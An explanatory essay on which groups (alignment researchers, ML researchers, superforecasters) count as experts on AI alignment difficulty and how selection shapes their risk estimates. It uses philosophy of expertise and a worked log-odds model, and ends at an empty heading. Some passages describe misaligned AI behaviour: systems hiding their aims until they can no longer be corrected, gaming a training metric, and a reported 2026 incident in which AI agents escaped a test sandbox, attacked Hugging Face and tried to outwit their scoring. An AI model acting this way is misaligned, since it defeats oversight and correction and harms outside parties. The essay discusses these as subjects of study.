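# Whose judgment about the difficulty of AI alignment counts as expert, and how selection shapes the answer

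## The three groups and what they have been asked

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Its difficulty includes how hard it is to align systems more capable than the people who check them. Nobody has measured this difficulty, and most of those who have to act on it (ministers, company boards, voters) cannot assess it themselves, so they rely on other people's estimates. These come mainly from three groups: alignment researchers, machine learning (ML) researchers, and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. The groups disagree widely, and how people came to be in each group may have biased its answer.

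The question of whom to believe reached the newspapers in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, resigned from its competitor Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* Newspaper readers can't check that figure. Hubinger's work on the problem is a reason to listen to him, but such work appeals most to people who already think the danger is real.

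### What aligning a system means

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals into it line by line. They score its behaviour on many tasks and adjust it until the scores rise. The resulting system scores well but may not pursue what the developers intended. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes two ways this can happen and credits both to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The first arises because numbers are easier to train on than the things they stand for. A robot police officer given the task of lowering the crime rate, for example, could do so by making crimes harder to report. The second is harder to detect. A system that had picked up a different goal in training would still have reason to behave well, because good behaviour keeps it in use and leads people to give it more responsibility. It would stop behaving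 well only once people could no longer correct it.

Current AI systems already fail visibly. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated environment during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to an outside investigation, summarised by the Czech technology site SMARTmania in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to outwit it.

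Nobody can yet test how alignment will go on systems far more capable than people. AI already helps to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades, but nobody has built a system that far exceeds people in all areas. Even if one existed, passing a test would prove little, because a misaligned system that was hiding its aims would behave like an aligned one, and the examiners could not fully follow its work. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whom many call a godfather of deep learning, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed not unreasonable, but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as the International Business Times reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger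 the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to disproof, and she likened claims that are not to religious arguments.

Her objection is strongest when the probabilities are small. Suppose one forecaster gives AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 3% chance and another gives it 0.4%. Humanity's survival to 2100 would barely show which forecast was better, as Astral Codex Ten points out in *The Extinction Tournament*, and extinction would leave nobody to compare them. The first forecaster gave survival a 97% chance and the second 99.6%, so survival would favour the second by a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1.

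How much this matters depends on when failures appear. The optimists in the Los Angeles Times article expect testing and monitoring to catch problems as they emerge, much as people dealt with the Y2K bug. If the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones, developers can learn alignment by trial and error, and their experience so far is good evidence of how hard it is. But that experience is a poor guide if the worst failures appear only once a system can resist correction. Estimates of the difficulty would then rest on argument and judgement, which is why people care whose judgement it is.

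### Who the groups are

An alignment researcher is someone whose main work is making advanced AI safe; many sources say "AI safety researcher". Alignment researchers work at AI companies, universities and non-profit institutes, and they have read the arguments about the problem and often written them. Astral Codex Ten describes those who work in AI safety and governance as people "already concerned" about AI who have given their careers to it. The standing objection to their estimates is based on this selection. Someone who looked into alignment at twenty-two and found it easy would probably have chosen other work, and so would be missing from any later survey of the field.

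ML researchers publish on learning systems or build them, usually without working on alignment. They far outnumber alignment researchers and, as a group, have less of a stake in the problem being grave. They know how the systems work. But a specialist in medical image recognition may never have studied how to supervise a system smarter than its supervisors, and critics doubt that skill in the first carries over to the second.

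Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers picked out because their probability forecasts proved accurate on questions that resolved within months or a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022, describes their record as one of accuracy "over short time horizons" in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Superforecasters did not enter forecasting because of AI. Critics reply that most of them also lack technical depth in it, and that skill at predicting next year's events may be of little use on a problem with no precedent.

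The boundaries between the groups are blurry. Hinton is an ML researcher by any standard but sounds like many alignment researchers, while Khlaaf has worked on safety inside OpenAI but rejects the whole style of claim that alignment researchers make. In the 2022 tournament, "domain experts" were participants whom the organisers recruited for knowledge of a subject. People often mistakenly quote the figures as if the term meant alignment researchers.

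### Risk estimates and alignment difficulty

Most surveys of these groups collect estimates of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe or extinction, and include no question about how hard alignment is. The best-known question comes from AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed ML researchers since 2016. Respondents estimate how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the wording that Kauk (2026) reproduces in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. This would include a war over AI that ended civilisation, or a plague that terrorists designed with the help of a perfectly obedient system. AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of the question at random, one of them with a limit of a hundred years, and none of the three isolates alignment.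 In 2023 the median answer to each version was 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

An estimate of AI risk can include a substantial share that does not depend on alignment failing. In a 2021 survey of people in AI safety and governance by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, summarised by Astral Codex Ten, respondents gave a median of about 10% for an AI-related catastrophe. They gave roughly equal probabilities to five named scenarios. Two of these, a war between countries that AI had somehow brought on and the deliberate misuse of AI by bad actors, do not require alignment to have failed. Yet the blog post's closing remarks make the easy and common mistake of treating the 10% as the chance that "unaligned AI will result in human extinction".

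Even for catastrophes that come from failed alignment, the difficulty of alignment is only one factor in the risk. One can estimate that risk by multiplying three probabilities: that AI far more capable than people exists by 2100, that the attempt to align it fails, and that developers deploy it anyway, in a position to do irreparable harm. The four forecasters below are invented.

| Forecaster | Such AI exists by 2100 | Alignment fails | Developers deploy it anyway | Risk estimate |
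|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90% | 30% | 80% | 21.6% |
| Ben | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0.9% |
| Carla | 80% | 12.5% | 50% | 5% |
| David | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |

Ada and Ben agree exactly about alignment, but her risk estimate is 24 times his because she expects powerful AI sooner and trusts companies less. Carla and David would appear to agree in any survey, although he thinks failure is four times as likely as she does. The title of *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the same distinction between whether alignment can succeed and whether success would be enough.

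Real forecasters behave like the invented ones. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, which is a point about politics at least as much as about engineering.

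People differ on that timing, and their dates are no firmer than their risk estimates. ML researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

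Individuals' estimates are defined even more loosely. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50% but gives no time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists both estimates and notes that they rest on different assumptions. Readers cannot tell from either estimate how hard Irving or Williams thinks alignment is.

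### How far apart the groups are

Probabilities in this debate express degrees of confidence, since there are no past cases to count. A group's answers are usually summarized by their median, the middle answer when they are ranked by size. This is sensible, but it hides how widely the answers vary. Among the 1,321 ML researchers who answered the AI Impacts question in 2023, Kauk reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%.

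| Group | Median | Log-odds | Outcome | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | about 10% | −2.20 | AI-related catastrophe | 2021 survey, in Astral Codex Ten |
| ML researchers | 10% | −2.20 | extinction or similar disempowerment | December 2024 survey, in Portfolio |
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | −5.52 | extinction by 2100 | 2022 tournament, in Astral Codex Ten |

The log-odds in the third column are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. On this scale 50% is 0, 5% is −2.94 and 95% is +2.94. Log-odds show differences between small probabilities better than percentages do. Moving from 0.4% to 5% is a drastic change of mind and moving from 50% to 54.6% is a slight one, but both are changes of 4.6 percentage points. In log-odds the changes are 2.57 and 0.18. Log-odds are also better for averaging. The plain average of 0.1% and 50% is about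 25%, which barely reflects how low the first answer is, while averaging the log-odds and converting back gives about 3%. Log-odds have no finite value at exactly 0% or 100%, and some of the ML researchers gave those answers.

Superforecasters give odds about 28 times smaller than those of the other two groups, a difference of 3.3 in log-odds. Part of that gap comes from wording, because their question covered only extinction. Wording can't explain all of it, because the domain experts in the same tournament answered the same question with 3%.

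The tie between the first two rows is weak evidence that alignment researchers are no more worried than ML researchers. The surveys were more than three years apart, and the ML researchers' median was still 5% in 2023.

Asking language models instead of people does not avoid the problem. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 of them. The median answer was 10%, and the answers varied far less than the human researchers' did. He thinks the models are probably reproducing what people have written, including published expert polls.

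That leaves two questions. The first is which of the three groups, if any, deserves deference, meaning that an outsider should adopt its estimate, wholly or in part, because of who its members are and without checking their reasons. The second is whether any group is free of selection, so that its estimate reflects the problem rather than how people came to join the group or answer the survey. The people whose views reach the public have often been selected in more than one way. In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews about AI risk with twelve current and former employees of the leading AI companies. SMARTmania reports that Palisade acknowledged finding them through its own contacts, and said that those with something to say were the most likely to agree and that members of safety teams were over-represented.

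## What makes someone an expert on a problem nobody has solved

Calling someone an expert usually implies that they know the answers, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) built this into his definition in *Experts*. An expert on a subject has more true beliefs about it than most people do, or fewer false ones. Because most people might be badly wrong, the expert must also know a substantial number of truths about the subject and be able to use them to find true answers to new questions. Goldman distinguishes expertise from a reputation for it, which people can have without knowing much.

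Goldman's strong definition of an expert is hard to apply to alignment. It requires extensive true beliefs about both a field's primary questions, which its researchers are trying to answer, and its secondary questions, which concern the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it. The primary question here is how hard it will be to align systems more capable than people. Suppose two researchers have read all the same papers, but one thinks the problem is nearly hopeless and the other thinks ordinary engineering will solve it. They can't both be largely right, so at most one of them is an expert in the strong sense, and nobody can yet tell which. Both are experts in Goldman's weak sense, which requires only a thorough knowledge of the secondary questions.

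Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) sets a standard for expertise that doesn't require being right. Experts need enough evidence to answer their field's questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. By this standard, Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were false. Experts may also leave questions open, and part of their competence is knowing what their field doesn't know. This suits an unsolved problem because it allows for an alignment expert whose answer is that nobody can tell yet. But it is hard to say how much evidence is enough for a reliable answer when nobody has been able to check any of the answers.

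Goldman (2018) later defined expertise by what experts can do for laypeople with their special knowledge or skill. By that definition, an alignment researcher who can find out why a current system misbehaves has useful expertise, but may not be able to help a minister judge systems that don't exist yet.

### How an outsider could choose between rival experts

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when experts disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and their track records.

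Goldman points out that a layperson can understand a statement perfectly and still be unable to tell whether it is true. This applies to the arguments about alignment, which look unusually accessible. Anyone can follow the thought that a system with the wrong goal might behave well until people can no longer correct it, but a layperson can't tell whether training tends to produce systems with lasting goals of their own. Goldman's fallback is for laypeople to watch experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, that is some sign that the first knows more. He warns that polish can pass for knowledge. The warning matters for alignment because alignment researchers have rehearsed these arguments for years, and an ML researcher who had never studied them would probably do badly in a debate even if alignment turned out to be easy.

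Comparing the number of people on each side doesn't help much either. ML researchers far outnumber alignment researchers, so the majority view depends on whom one counts. Goldman gives the example that a layperson would have no reason to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. What matters is how reliable the people on each side are and how independently they formed their opinions. Their independence is doubtful wherever many of them learned the arguments from the same few authors.

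A credential certifies that someone has mastered what the institution awarding it considers fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that its holder can train and analyse learning systems. But no degree certifies the ability to judge how systems far more capable than people will behave, and no university could write an exam to test that ability, because the examiners would need to know the right answers.

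Interests and biases are easier for outsiders to discover, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In alignment, interests point in several directions. People at AI companies gain if customers and regulators believe the products are controllable, while institutes that work on alignment depend on donors who take the problem seriously. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is worse than an individual's, because the colleagues a layperson might consult have it too. He mentions research communities that habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to attract funding. Superforecasters have less at stake than the other groups, which counts in their favour, but they may still lack relevant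 knowledge.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. Few people today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A layperson who sees someone repeatedly get such predictions right can infer that the person knows something, without learning any astronomy. Luck is an implausible explanation when each question has thousands of possible answers, as when engineers look for a sequence of steps that will land a spacecraft on the Moon.

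Nobody has a track record on aligning systems far beyond human ability. Superforecasters have track records, but on other questions. Even good records can mislead people about whom to trust. In *Track Records*, Alice Huang built a computational model in which everyone can see everyone else's record perfectly, and found that choosing whom to believe by track record could still lower the community's accuracy and hide the real experts.

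A layperson therefore has to rely on arguments that are easier to follow than to check, and on some knowledge of people's motives. That is enough to discount a company's reassurance about its own product, but not to choose between two sincere, well-read researchers who disagree.

### Cognitive islands

Goldman's preferred method works only if events eventually show outsiders who was right. C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* examines fields where this doesn't happen. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if people need expertise in it to recognise who else has it. A field is an island when it has no test of expertise whose result an outsider can read, and no link to another field that has such a test.

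Aeronautical engineering isn't an island, because anyone can see that planes rarely crash. Particle physics isn't one either, even though outsiders can't tell a good result from a bad one. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and outsiders can see that reactors work, so they can extend their trust in the engineers to the physicists. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely islands. A person with bad moral judgement will not recognise good moral advice, and no other field depends on such advice in a way that would expose the mistake.

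Outsiders can partly check expertise in alignment through ML engineering, a closely related field. Millions of people use ML products, and the success of those products is a good reason to believe ML researchers about how to train a system. It is much weaker support for their views on how hard alignment will be, because we would expect a chatbot to answer politely today whether alignment is going to be easy or very hard. Nguyen uses the term "cognitive swamps" for near-islands, where tests exist but are so obscure that outsiders can't use them for a time. His example is high finance before the mortgage crash. Alignment fits that description better than it fits a true island. Outsiders eventually got a clear test of the financiers when the market collapsed, but people working on alignment want above all to avoid a test of that kind.

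Nguyen draws two consequences for islands, and both apply to alignment to some degree. The first is that people who disagree can't settle the matter by consulting experts, because they will choose different experts. Someone convinced by the arguments for danger will regard the people who made them as the field's deepest thinkers, while a sceptic will regard them as the most mistaken. The second is what he calls a runaway echo chamber. People with a mistaken starting view use it to pick their advisers, the advisers confirm it, and confidence grows. This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. A community of alignment researchers could fall into it, and so could a department of ML researchers who consider the subject science fiction, just as easily.

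Nguyen argues that experts on an island can still be useful, because people who know a little can find those who know more. In one of his cases, an adviser keeps raising objections that a student, on reflection, finds better than the original view. The student has good reason to think the adviser is more expert, even though they began by disagreeing. An ML researcher who spends some months reading the alignment literature is in a similar position and can judge its authors better than a minister can. Few ML researchers have done this, and those who choose to may not be typical.

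### Regularity and feedback

Experts may exist even if outsiders can't identify them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from rival schools, tried to work out when to trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people with remarkable judgement, such as fire commanders who can tell when a building is about to collapse. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

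They settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that what a person can observe reliably predicts what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those patterns through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions. Some can spot a dangerous infection before blood tests detect it, because infections have early signs and the nurses have seen many infants and soon learned which ones were ill. Stock pickers fail the first condition because if public information did predict a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

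| | Weather forecaster | Chess player | Someone judging the alignment of future systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judgement | whether it will rain tomorrow | which move is best | whether a system more capable than its makers will do what they intend |
| Regularity | good for rain and temperature, poorer for hail | very high, with fixed rules | unknown |
| Feedback | the next day | within the game | none yet |
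| Practice | hundreds of forecasts a year | about 10,000 hours for a master | no cases |

Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals, but they do worse at hail (in the first column) than at routine rain and temperature. Kahneman and Klein use hail as an example of a task that professionals have had less opportunity to master. Skill can therefore vary within a single job depending on how much practice each task allows, and nobody can practice judging systems that don't exist.

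The two conditions apply to intuition, but people can also reach conclusions by calculation. An astronomer can predict an eclipse in 2130 because the theory of planetary motion has passed many other tests. An alignment researcher with a theory of that quality would not need feedback from the systems in question. No such theory exists, so estimates of alignment difficulty depend heavily on intuitions about which arguments are plausible, and the two conditions apply to those intuitions.

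People can feel sure of their judgment without being experts. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and was sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. An alignment researcher who is certain of doom and an engineer who is certain that the problem is minor may both be making judgments as unreliable as his.

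Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected the people he had picked and took their illness as confirmation of his skill. Someone who tests AI systems could make a milder version of this mistake, gaining confidence in the method each time a misaligned system passed by hiding its aims.

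Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts close to zero on their scale of regularity, because history depends on too many accidents. Alignment difficulty might rank higher, because it depends on how training methods work, and these may follow stable laws even if nobody has found them. A researcher with an excellent grasp of alignment would still lose some of that advantage if asked in a survey to estimate risk instead, because risk also depends on political events.

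The philosopher Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices'. That seems too sweeping. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, but poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists and intelligence analysts. Judging future AI systems is more like intelligence analysis, where outcomes are hard to predict and good feedback is scarce.

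### Three kinds of competence

Shanteau listed auditors among both the professions that judge well and those that judge poorly. They are good at judging hard figures such as unpaid invoices but may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal among professionals. Outsiders can easily miss it because the same person, with the same job title, does both tasks.

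For alignment, the important distinction is between knowing the literature, doing the technical work and predicting outcomes. If a new disease appeared, a historian of medicine might know every past epidemic and every theory of how epidemics end. A virologist could grow the virus and take it apart. An actuary might be better than either at estimating next year's deaths, provided the disease resembled earlier ones. It would be a mistake to ask which of the three is "the expert", and a health minister would want to hear from them all.

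Alignment researchers are the ones who know the literature, including which proposals for supervising a more capable system people have tried and what went wrong. Many of them also run experiments, so they share some of the technical competence of ML researchers, who know why a training run failed or how much a change in the data alters a system's behaviour. Superforecasters are skilled at prediction, though their record is limited to short-term forecasts.

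A good estimate of alignment difficulty needs knowledge of the alignment literature, technical knowledge, and skill at assigning probabilities. Without the literature, a forecaster may not have thought of the ways alignment could fail. Technical knowledge lets them tell realistic failures from those that merely make a good story. Someone with both may still not know whether "quite likely" should mean 5% or 60%. Unlike the other two competences, mastery of the literature can leave a person no nearer the truth if the literature itself is on the wrong track.

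### Who trespasses on whom

Ballantyne calls it epistemic trespassing when experts pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, then announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found no such effect. Pauling trespassed on an established field, but Ballantyne is more interested in what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, for example, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Anyone who answers confidently from just one of them is trespassing, often without realising it.

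The difficulty of alignment is a question of this sort, and all three groups trespass on it. ML researchers trespass when they dismiss the problem without having read the arguments. They may have the skills to weigh the evidence, but they lack part of it. Superforecasters usually lack the technical skills and much of the evidence. Alignment researchers are within their expertise when they explain how a training method could fail, but they go beyond it when they attach a probability and a date to human extinction, because that takes forecasting skill and knowledge of politics that their work doesn't teach.

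Ballantyne examines three defences a trespasser might offer. The boldest is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, which he accepts in the case of astrology. Khlaaf's comparison of untestable claims about AI to religious arguments comes close to this defence. Ballantyne would reply that outsiders can easily be wrong when they call a field worthless, so they have to show what is wrong with its evidence. Khlaaf has a better claim than most to have done that, since she was a safety engineer at OpenAI. Another defence is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the question, which is hard to believe when informed people are still arguing about it.

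The defence that matters most for superforecasters is that their skills transfer. Ballantyne describes a 1941 experiment in which schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, the boys who had first learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it than the rest. Their knowledge transferred because the same principle applied at both depths. Good forecasters also follow general principles, such as starting from how often similar things have happened before, but it is unclear what counts as similar in the case of alignment. Ballantyne adds that trespassers whose skills transfer still lack the other field's evidence.

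He advises trespassers to learn the other field or stop giving confident answers. He also mentions a third option, making conditional claims. An ML researcher can say that if future systems learn the way current ones do, a certain method of supervision will probably keep working, and leave others to judge how likely that condition is. This would make many disagreements about alignment easier to locate, because two people can agree on the conditional claim and differ only about whether its condition will hold.

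Ballantyne's critics think he draws the boundaries too firmly. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers can justify themselves more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided they have a good sense of how and to whom to defer. On alignment, knowing whom to defer to requires knowing who the experts are, which is the question at issue. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. If alignment researchers define them, and count as experts only people who have spent years on the subject, the definition will exclude most sceptics.

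### Whether there is a field at all

One could also conclude that nobody is speaking outside their field, because the question belongs to no field. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued along these lines in a 2021 blog post, *AI Timelines*. He held that no established field of expertise covers forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI researchers build the systems, which is a different job from predicting where they will lead. His own forecasts therefore neither contradicted an expert consensus nor had the support of one. If he is right, neither the worried nor the unworried can win the argument by saying that the experts agree with them, and politicians may have to act before any expert consensus forms.

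The argument is weaker for alignment than for forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, since alignment has a research community with its own papers and methods. The best reply to the argument is that this community now gets feedback. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim, then asked four teams who didn't know the aim to investigate the model. Three teams found it. Because the organisers knew the answer, each team could learn whether it was right. With enough exercises like this, people could meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for one skill, finding hidden aims in current models, and outsiders could see their scores. Researchers can also check their expectations against unplanned failures, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

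The feedback is partial because the model in the experiment was no more capable than the people examining it, and because they were looking for an aim that other people had planted. A team that is good at this may or may not be good at examining a system that understands the examination better than they do. Whether the experimenters are slowly becoming experts in Goldman's strong sense depends on how closely the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. If they differ greatly, the experimenters are becoming experts on something else, as Kahneman's interviews made him an expert on how candidates behave in interviews. Researchers can test part of this before any system far exceeds people. They can use their results on one generation of models to predict how the next will behave, write the predictions down, and see how quickly the predictions fail as the models improve.

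## Kinds of selection and how far each can shift an estimate

Until researchers have scores of that kind, outsiders must rely on the estimates people already give, and a group's estimate depends partly on how its members came to join it. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion, for example, believe in God, though most philosophers do not. The difference probably arises in part because believers find the subject more worth studying. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, one participant complained that quoting a survey result on AI risk without a caveat was like citing those specialists to show that most philosophers are theists. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't establish how large the distortion is or where it enters.

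### Five filters

Selection by entry happens when people choose a field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes how this affects forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. A person's forecast depends on what they know about AI and on things that have little to do with knowledge, such as a hopeful temperament. People who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to go into the subfield that aims to build it, artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the forecasts AI Impacts compared, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that subfield.

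Survival covers whatever decides who remains, including hiring, funding, boredom and resignation. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. According to SMARTmania, Neel Nanda, who has stayed at Google DeepMind, told Palisade Research's interviewers that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. If the people who leave an AI company are more worried than their colleagues, the average level of worry among staff falls even if nobody changes their mind.

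Invitation is a researcher's decision about whom to ask. For its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI conferences and journals. This is a sensible way to find ML researchers, but Portfolio reports that it probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less in those places. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) used a narrower list, on which everyone was already at least somewhat persuaded that AI threatens humanity's existence. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential early organisation in the field, was available, although many interviewees criticised it.

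Readers make the same kind of decision when they listen only to people who have spent years on AI risk, which leaves out most sceptics.

Response selection happens when people decide whether to answer a survey. In 2023 AI Impacts reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. In the 2024 survey the rate was 10%. A low rate doesn't bias a survey if people's views don't affect whether they answer. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues looked for signs of this bias in the 2023 survey.

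Selection by publicity occurs when people choose whose estimate to repeat. Evan Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% as his own estimate for the next decade, but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article attributes it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and shortens the period to "this decade". Marcus Williams's 70% estimate in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* came through BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) put nine alarmed experts into one headline, and readers can't tell how many calm experts the editors passed over.

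### Changes of mind

These filters change a group's average by changing who is in the group, without changing what anybody thinks. Two other processes do change minds, and people often confuse them with selection.

The learning effect is the change in a person's estimate that comes from studying the problem. An ML researcher might read about systems that behave well only while people can correct them, find the argument better than expected, and raise their estimate from 3% to 10%. Another might read the same papers, find them weak, and lower their estimate to 1%.

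The other is motivated reasoning, which here means drifting towards a conclusion because one's salary, friends or reputation have come to depend on it. According to SMARTmania, when the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged people to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

A learning effect doesn't necessarily bring people closer to the truth. Newcomers to alignment read what earlier entrants wrote. If those entrants were unusually worried, they probably spent more effort looking for ways things could go wrong than for reasons they wouldn't. A newcomer with no prior opinion could then pick up their bias through honest and diligent study.

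### A field in which nobody knows more than anyone else

To isolate the effect of entry, suppose that 10,000 computer science students have all read the same article about AI risk and that none knows more than any other. Their estimates still differ, for reasons such as temperament and taste in novels. In log-odds, the estimates follow a normal distribution with a median of −2.94 (a probability of 5%) and a standard deviation of 1.5, so about two thirds of the students give estimates between 1.2% and 19%.

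Students go into alignment if their estimate is above 20%, and otherwise they do something else. A standard formula for the upper part of a normal distribution gives the average log-odds of those who enter:

mean = μ + σ × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − μ) / σ

- μ is the average log-odds of the whole population, −2.94.
- σ is the standard deviation, 1.5.
- c is the cutoff for entering, 20%, which is −1.39 in log-odds.
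- a is the distance from the population's average to the cutoff, counted in standard deviations. Here it is 1.04.
- Φ(a) is the share of the population below the cutoff, so 1 − Φ(a) is the share that enters, 0.1495.
- φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, which is e^(−a²/2)/√(2π), or 0.2326.

The formula uses the height of the bell curve, φ(a), because this height equals the sum of the entrants' distances above the population average, in standard deviations, divided by the size of the whole population. Dividing φ(a) by the share who enter gives the average distance per entrant, 0.2326/0.1495 = 1.556 standard deviations, or 2.33 in log-odds. The entrants' mean log-odds are therefore −2.94 + 2.33 = −0.61, which converts to about 35%.

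About 1,500 of the 10,000 students enter the field. Their median estimate is about 31%, a little below the mean of 35%, which a few very high answers raise. A newspaper could truthfully report that the typical alignment researcher puts the risk at 31% and the typical student at 5%, although the researchers know exactly as much as everyone else.

Students who stay out are a selected group too. Their mean log-odds correspond to 3.4%, which is below the population's 5%, but only by 0.41 in log-odds, because they are most of the population. Similarly, AI Impacts argues that in forecasts of human-level AI, groups outside the field probably lean the other way, but are so much larger that most of the bias is in the field. It adds that people sorting themselves into fields does no harm if everyone's opinion counts equally. Averaging all 10,000 students gives 5% again. Selection becomes a problem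 when one group supplies most of the estimates. Of the 41 public statements since 2000 that AI Impacts counted in one collection, 29 came from AI or AGI researchers.

The result depends heavily on the spread of opinion, which the table varies in two ways. The middle columns use a fixed cutoff of 20%, and the last column always includes the most worried 15% of students. The means are averages of log-odds, converted back to probabilities.

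| Standard deviation | Share entering, cutoff 20% | Entrants' mean | Entrants' median | Mean if the most worried 15% enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 22% | 22% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 6% | 28% | 26% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 35% | 31% | 35% |
| 2.0 | 22% | 44% | 38% | 54% |

With a fixed cutoff, every entrant is above 20% by definition, and the spread of the students' opinions determines how far above. If a fixed share enters instead, the shift in log-odds is 1.556 times the standard deviation. If the students all agreed, selecting on their opinions could not move the average. This kind of selection is therefore strongest on subjects, such as alignment, where informed people disagree a lot and can't settle the matter.

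Real opinions are at least as spread out as the invented ones. Portfolio reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median answer was 10% and 26% of respondents gave 25% or more. A normal distribution with those two properties has a standard deviation of about 1.7. Some of that spread is probably noise from people who picked a number in a few seconds, and such answers are unlikely to affect anyone's choice of career. If half the variance is noise, the part that could influence who enters the field has a standard deviation of 1.2.

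### Weak filters in a row

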